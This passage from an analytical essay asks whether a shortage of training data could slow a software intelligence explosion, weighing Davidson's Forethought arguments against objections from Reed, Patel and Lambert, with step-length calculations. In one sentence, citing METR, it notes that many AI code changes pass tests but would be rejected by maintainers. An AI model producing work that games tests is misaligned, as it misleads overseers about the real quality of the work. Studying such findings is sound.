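Some skills carry over from practice to real work. In the Meta experiment, the fixer learned from tests alone but also got better at repairing bugs that people described in ordinary language. DeepSeek's synthetic tasks helped with unfamiliar tools.

In DeepSeek's experiment, a model that had RL only in coding and search environments didn't improve on the same three tests of tool use. This supports The Plateau's assumption that skills learned in one field may not help in another. But in The Plateau, companies also struggle to overcome this limit, whereas DeepSeek responded by having a model build environments for the missing skills.

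There is also some evidence about longer work. After training on 2,000 office tasks, Zeng and colleagues' model averaged 163 turns per test assignment, up from 25, and often reached the 250-turn limit. After training on the full set of tasks, it got better results in an average of 86 turns and seldom reached the limit, apparently because it had learned to finish a job efficiently as well as to keep going.

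DeepSeek found that RL kept improving its model's results on very long programming tasks when the model could use up to a million tokens. These tasks might take a person much less than the month of human thought that Aschenbrenner equated with a million tokens, because an agent uses many of its tokens to read files and program output.

These results make it plausible that self-built environments can teach models to plan and correct mistakes over a working day or more. OpenBrain's researchers need to choose among projects that may take months to prove useful. The experiments don't test that skill, and a benchmark for it would need the kind of grader that the training lacks.

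Reproducing published research offers a partial way around this, because the paper already contains the expected result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from reproducing about 20% of results on one such benchmark, CORE-Bench, in 2024 to solving nearly all of it fifteen months later. Such tasks could teach a model to run experiments well, but they leave out deciding which experiments are worth running.

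### How much research models lead

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised it. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so anyone who doubts model graders has reason to be a little cautious about the number.

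The increase is striking, but the share of work Claude leads is a poor guide to how much faster research is moving. If Claude's 26% took no time and the other 74% went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of 1.35. In practice, Claude also helps with the work that people lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed that August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic's assessment is compatible with the story so far.

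Claude wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its main software, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people made most of the decisions about what to do in a typical coding session. Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it, and did more work per instruction when the person knew the subject well. The paper covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 across many occupations, so its findings may not describe Anthropic's own researchers.

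Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing research taste. It compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This is progress on a skill that *AI 2027* treats as unusually hard to train. However, researchers may choose worse than usual at difficult moments, which would make Claude look better by comparison. Choosing a next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing which project should get months of computing power.

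## Could a shortage of data slow an intelligence explosion?

In *AI 2027*, once OpenBrain's staff can no longer keep up, AI systems have to make nearly everything the next AI system learns from. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion give very little detail about how AI systems would do this.

A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a forum post that models such an explosion, asked whether a shortage of data could slow it. The reader wrote that a lot of recent progress came from having enough computing power to train on the internet and most books, and that more researchers, human or AI, couldn't find another internet. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who apparently wrote the reply, conceded that not thinking carefully about data was "one of the biggest weaknesses of this model" and of most other thinking on the subject. He said AI systems would have to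 find untapped sources, build environments and write demonstrations themselves, but that made-to-order material might work much better than web pages, which are poorly suited to teaching real-world tasks.

In his September 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson thinks a lack of data might delay the automation of AI research, but would only slow the intelligence explosion that follows, not stop it from accelerating. He would be surprised if the shortage made the explosion take more than twice as long.

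### What could run short

Davidson separates the quantity, quality and coverage of data. A company that lacks quantity needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more coding environments of the same difficulty. One that lacks quality needs better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard math problems. One that lacks coverage has no data at all on some skills. For example, it might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of anyone building one. OpenAI's Project Mercury may have left the company with this gap.

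He isn't worried about the quantity of data once the explosion starts. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, so an explosion driven by software doesn't need ever more data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments. And a company whose computing power stays fixed couldn't train on ten times as much data even if it had it. This seems right, and it rules out the simplest version of the data wall.

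Davidson dates the start of the explosion to "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its people. Using both might give it ten times as much research labor as people alone. If labor and computing power each account for half of software progress, software progress would become about √10, or roughly 3, times as fast, and AI progress as a whole about twice as fast.

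People therefore still matter a great deal at parity, because they do the work for which training data is scarcest. Davidson expects human experts to keep helping with demonstrations and environments until "fairly deep" into the explosion. OpenBrain is well past parity in June 2027, but it would still progress only half as fast without its human researchers.

### Above the level of human experts

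Companies now improve data quality mostly by getting more out of what people already know. They filter out bad text, pay experts for demonstrations, and have models rebuild software that people wrote. Davidson calls the best data they can easily get this way the "human-quality ceiling". To exceed it, an AI system has to produce better demonstrations than any it has seen. Doing so takes the amplification step from *AI 2027* and a lot of scarce computing power.

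He has good reasons to think it possible. Experts can already write and check problems that they couldn't solve, and RL can then find solutions that no person could have demonstrated. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites evidence that models stop improving, or even get worse, when developers repeatedly train them on their own unfiltered output. But it also cites several methods that avoid this by selecting or improving the output first.

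One reader of Epoch AI's newsletter expected companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom training environments by the time they automate AI research, and gave this as a main reason for doubting a software-only intelligence explosion. AI systems would have to do equivalent work for the next stage without experts to copy, which would be harder than paying human experts such as bankers.

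Davidson replies that the loss of human experts makes every later step harder by about the same amount. Suppose three successive steps would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The explosion lasts 31.5 months instead of 21, but each step still takes half as long as the one before.

The argument fails if the handicap grows quickly enough. In every row of this table, the first step takes 50% longer than it would have without the handicap. The rows differ in the size of the handicap on later steps.

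| What happens to the handicap | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap at all | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Stays at 1.5 times | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| Grows from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.4 times | 18 months | 13.5 months | 10 months |
| Grows from 1.5 to 3 to 6 times | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Grows from 1.5 to 4.5 to 13.5 times | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

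If each step would otherwise take half as long as the one before, steps keep getting shorter as long as the handicap less than doubles each time. That margin is comfortable, but it depends on the choice of 12, 6 and 3 months as step lengths, and Davidson's earlier work suggests a much smaller margin.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* measures the returns to research by *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when accumulated research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. The median estimate of *r* is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and the post estimates a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates. In the simplest model of this kind, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, that is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. A handicap that grew by 13% per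 doubling would be enough to stop the acceleration.

Davidson also treats computing power as a more serious constraint than data. Some new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs. He writes in the Forethought essay that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast had training runs not grown, the estimate of *r* should be halved, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. The same reasoning seems to apply to human data, especially since Epoch AI thinks better data might explain most measured software progress. If a quarter of past progress came from human data that AI can't replace, an *r* of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, and each doubling would take about 8% longer than the last.

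He would presumably answer that AI can replace human data, but at a higher cost. A fixed extra cost does affect every step equally, but his answer also requires AI-made data to keep getting better throughout the explosion. Experiments so far show that models can make good coding tasks and office demonstrations, but they don't show that the quality keeps rising once there is no stronger teacher model.

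Davidson raises a more optimistic possibility in a footnote. Many companies already buy data close to the ceiling. If quality gets gradually harder to improve as they approach it, past progress already includes some of the slowdown, and passing the ceiling would remove an obstacle that used to get worse every year. He thinks an abrupt change is more likely, because surpassing an expert is such a different job from copying one. But he considers it plausible that software progress hasn't slowed in fields where data is already near the ceiling, and if so, the effect is probably small.

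### Techniques nobody has written about

Davidson's main worry about coverage is what he calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers to programmers' questions and pieces of code. When an AI system invents something equally important, there will be no such collection. A good human researcher could learn the new technique from a few papers, but a model that needs far more examples might not. AI could therefore fall behind people on the techniques it invents, even if it matches them on existing ones.

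The obvious solution is for the AI to write about its inventions. It would have to produce a huge and varied collection of explanations and working examples. This would take computing power, and models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human writing. A company could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ones.

According to Davidson, this too lengthens each step without affecting later steps more than earlier ones, and the problem disappears once models learn efficiently enough. He is probably right about the later stages. At the start, though, the delay should grow with each step, because human writing goes out of date gradually. If it adds 10% to the first step, 50% to the second and 100% to the third, steps of 12, 6 and 3 months become about 13, 9 and 6 months, which is still an acceleration. But if the first step takes 12 months and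 each later one would have been only 11% shorter than the last, as with an *r* of 1.2, the same delays produce steps of about 13, 16 and 19 months, which is a slowdown.

The slowdown caused by human writing losing relevance has a limit, which it reaches when that writing is completely irrelevant. A data shortage is therefore a reason to expect a slow start rather than a permanent stop. A slow start would still matter, because *AI 2027* fits everything from the superhuman coder to Agent-4 into about six months.

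A reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter argued that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, which a researcher can do only by learning from a few examples at a time. If so, an explosion may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Davidson anticipates part of this in a footnote. He writes that at parity, people would still do the low-data work, and that AI systems working alone could get by with constant checking, testing and a lot of extra thinking.

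That would get a company to parity, but it would leave the hardest part of the job to people or to AI systems that do it badly. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), more efficient AI lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, but those researchers eventually have to wait for work that AI can't yet do. If keeping research taste up to date is part of that work, running more copies won't help much. The paper's simulations, which vary the uncertain inputs, still produce an explosion 49% of the time.

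### AI companies as their own source of data

Davidson expects data to be less of a problem in AI research than elsewhere because an AI company can observe the work directly. If its model designs experiments badly, the company can study the failures, have AI systems spend a long time producing better demonstrations, and build tests and environments for the missing skill. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that data could limit progress much more in some fields than in others.

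Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research centre GovAI, told Transformer that data would be a problem even for AI research. That research includes running computing clusters the size of small cities, coordinating dozens of research programmes and producing chips. Much of the knowledge needed for this work exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done, so better sample efficiency wouldn't help a model learn it.

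Reed imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering the AI's questions. He suspected that a company would need months of this just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use the new kind of data would take even longer. Such delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years.

Coordinating research programmes is a better example for this stage than chipmaking, because a software intelligence explosion by definition doesn't need better chips. A company has years of emails, meeting notes and results from its own programmes, but these cover only a few dozen programmes, and nobody knows how the ones it rejected would have turned out. Davidson's answer to Transformer was that "The market economy will find a way". Money can pay for more programmes at once, but the outcome of a year-long programme still can't be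 known after two months.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a related objection to *AI 2027* in his April 2025 post *State of play of AI progress*. He argued that data is the key to better models and that working on it is messy, because researchers look through examples, develop intuitions and take expensive gambles. While building a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved math and reasoning, which he called a lucky find. An AI system that tries thousands of small changes to raise a single score might never look for such an effect.

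The best reply came from a commenter who thought a rapid explosion was likely. *AI 2027* assumes that people without AI would need about five more years to get from superhuman coders to a system that can do all AI research, including the messy work on data, so it doesn't claim that automating code is enough. A company could train an AI for that work by rewarding ideas that improve a model in small experiments, and through the kind of forecasting that Aschenbrenner and Clymer describe. The commenter was less sure that the skill would carry over to large training runs.

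Automated search could find something like the Tülu 3 result if it measured every dataset's effect on many skills instead of one. It would be much worse at finding benefits that appear only in large models or that no test measures.

By March 2026, Lambert accepted that AI was improving itself. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicted that the process would lose efficiency as it grew. He estimated that over 90% of the difficulty in the final stages of training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging other skills. He also doubted that thousands of similar agents could work usefully on one problem, because they would tend to produce the same ideas and their work would still have to wait for the judgment of the best few researchers.

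He illustrated this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 10% of a job has to wait for those few people, even infinitely many agents can make the whole job at most ten times faster. This objection is strong for a company in which people still direct the work but weaker once AI systems have good taste, so the argument again depends on whether they can acquire it.

### How far AI is from human learning

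All the optimistic accounts eventually rely on AI that learns from far less data. How far away such AI is depends partly on the measure used. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 to 100 trillion sees 50,000 to 500,000 times as many as that person.

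Patel writes that companies still need hundreds of experts for each new skill, and even hire specialists to turn old documents into well-formatted Word files. People don't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. If this kind of training is what makes models better, a model would need a vast number of expert demonstrations of every part of the job to work as an AI researcher, lawyer or manager.

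Larger models need somewhat less data, but Patel shows that size alone can't close the gap. He uses a formula from Chinchilla, a well-known study of how language models improve, in which a model's prediction error is

*E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), *D* is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants. When a developer divides its computing power in the best way, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model makes the size term disappear, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the error. The developer can then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 9. Patel rounds this to 10, which is tiny beside a gap of 50,000.

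Some of his readers objected that this formula measures how well a model predicts the next word, which people are bad at too. A small improvement in prediction might bring a large improvement in another ability, such as learning from examples in a prompt. These are fair points about the formula, but they don't explain why companies keep buying so many demonstrations.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most comparisons of AI's sample efficiency with people's are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent almost two decades learning how objects move, with a brain that evolution prepared to learn such things. In one experiment the post describes, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 when researchers disguised the ladders, enemies and other objects, because they could no longer rely on what they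 already knew about how such things usually behave.

The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that a gap remains even in a fair comparison. Nobody can produce a good driver by giving a general learning algorithm 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a car. He wrote that this approach, if it were possible, would have been far easier than what self-driving companies did.

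Davidson takes human beings as proof that much more efficient learning is possible, so AI researchers only need to find the method. But the post on the sample-efficiency gap concludes that most ways of closing the gap would take more computing power than today's leading systems use. That would be a problem for Davidson's argument, because a software explosion has to happen without additional computing power. Byrnes disagrees with the post and thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train human-level AI with the right algorithm. *AI 2027* is closer to Byrnes, putting the brain about 4,000 times ahead of Agent-4 in computing efficiency. If that is right, computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, but these estimates of how much computation a brain does are very uncertain.

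Davidson admits that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far, so he doesn't rely on that improvement alone. Models might instead learn on the job by accumulating notes in their working memory, probably as lists of numbers rather than words, or use a little real experience to generate a lot of synthetic practice. Failing that, AI researchers could look for an entirely new method.

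One of Patel's readers called this plan circular because it relies on AI that learns badly to discover how to learn well. Another reader replied that an inefficient system can find an efficient method without contradiction, though the search would take a lot of resources. That is right, but the system still needs some way to recognize the method when it finds it.

### Can a company recognize a better learning method from inside?

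The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI company can find a highly efficient learning method using mostly its own digital tasks. Davidson thinks it can, but Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that it can't. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Reed accepts for the sake of argument that a company might automate AI research, but expects its systems to get better at tests and not at much else.

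Reed observes that models become good at what they practice. Coding is an exception among jobs because the internet contains the work itself. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions and advice. He writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a company's second large round of investment). Training a model on descriptions and advice is like teaching AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go, from chess commentary instead of games. Even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency would not help a model that has no examples.

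He thinks simulated practice wouldn't solve this, because a company can't check its simulation without access to the real thing. He points to METR's finding that maintainers would reject many code changes that pass the tests. If that happens in software, it is hard to see how an isolated company could test whether a new model would be better at winning an election. Markets are even harder to simulate, because customers' reactions to a new product don't exist until somebody sells it. No simulator could contain those reactions, however intelligent.

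Davidson replies that a company needs its learning method, rather than its trained model, to work in other domains. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method can learn both games. Engineers developed the Transformer for language, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savanna and now use it to do string theory. So the poor generalization of trained models, which worries Patel and Reed, is little evidence of how widely a new learning method would work.

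This is the most persuasive part of Davidson's case, and it answers the argument from coding environments quite well. A company can improve its learning method using math and programming, without building a simulated election, and then test how quickly the method learns *World of Warcraft*, accounting software or an obscure government computer system. If it learns all of them from a little practice, it will probably do well at many other things.

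Reed, however, doubts that AI researchers could judge which of two methods for learning on the job is better without "a real problem set to test it on". He says that evolution had one, and emphasizes that its problems were real and varied. Davidson also uses evolution as evidence, but he emphasizes how far human learning spread beyond the problems that produced it.

The success of AlphaZero and Transformers supports Davidson's claim that good methods transfer, but it doesn't show that a company could pick the best method using only tasks with quick, clear feedback. AlphaZero moved from chess to Go, but both games have fixed rules and a clear winner. Researchers knew that Transformers worked on images because they had real images to test them on. Each method spread widely once people gave it data and a grader in the new field. A method that learns any computer program in an afternoon might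 still be bad at jobs where the results take a year and have several possible causes.

The company Davidson describes would still check its methods on a few real-world tasks, and its own research gives it at least one messy, slow, real task at all times. The delay Reed's objection implies depends on how many outside tasks the company needs and how long they take. If a few dozen jobs lasting several weeks each are enough, the delay is months, but if the company needs hundreds of year-long projects from many industries, the delay is years, and it has to sell or lend its AI to the rest of the economy first.

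An outsider could test part of this now by developing a learning method on one set of digital tasks and then measuring how well it works on real jobs with slow feedback. The result wouldn't be decisive, because today's methods are much weaker, but it would be better evidence than the examples of chess, Go or the savanna.

Lambert thinks people pay too much attention to sample efficiency. Commenting on Patel's essay, he compared this focus to planning a career around one's weaknesses, and argued that AI companies will transform the world by building on what already works. Patel agreed that this makes sense for the companies, but replied that comparing AI with people shows what researchers still have to solve. Both can be right, because AI can be extremely valuable without learning efficiently, but Agent-4 and Agent-5 need to be good at things nobody trained them to do.

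### Data for everyone else's jobs

After an intelligence explosion, an AI company would have an AI that was brilliant at AI research but had never practiced most other jobs. Davidson thinks it could learn them quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from in each occupation. At $100 an hour, the recordings would cost about $67 million per occupation, or $53 billion for 800 occupations, which is roughly what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

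Whether 300 years of recordings is enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. A person might need ten years to become an expert. An AI that needs 30 times as much experience could learn enough from the 300 years, but one that needs 1,000 times as much would need 10,000 years of recordings, which would take those 1,000 people a decade to make.

Davidson suggests that AI companies could overcome businesses' reluctance to share their data by paying them more than they would ever have earned, or by training a separate AI for each customer. But in a footnote to the Forethought essay, he gives an example in which companies don't sell their data even though all of them could gain. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, and the company that held out gets $4 of it because everyone else needs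 what it has. So when all three sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less and would do better to hold out. No two will sell without the third, since that would leave them with $1 between them instead of $2.

Reed still guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because a firm that refused to let AI learn its work would soon face rivals that had allowed it. He also imagines AI companies hiring people to work with cameras and motion sensors, but he expects this to be slow and expensive. He adds that jobs may change as AI takes over parts of them, which would soon make some recordings outdated.

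Davidson and Reed therefore both expect AI companies to need a lot of data from human workers even after automating their own research. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 doesn't need recordings of human workers. Davidson's scenario is otherwise much closer to *AI 2027* than Reed's is, but in it people resume recording workers on camera.
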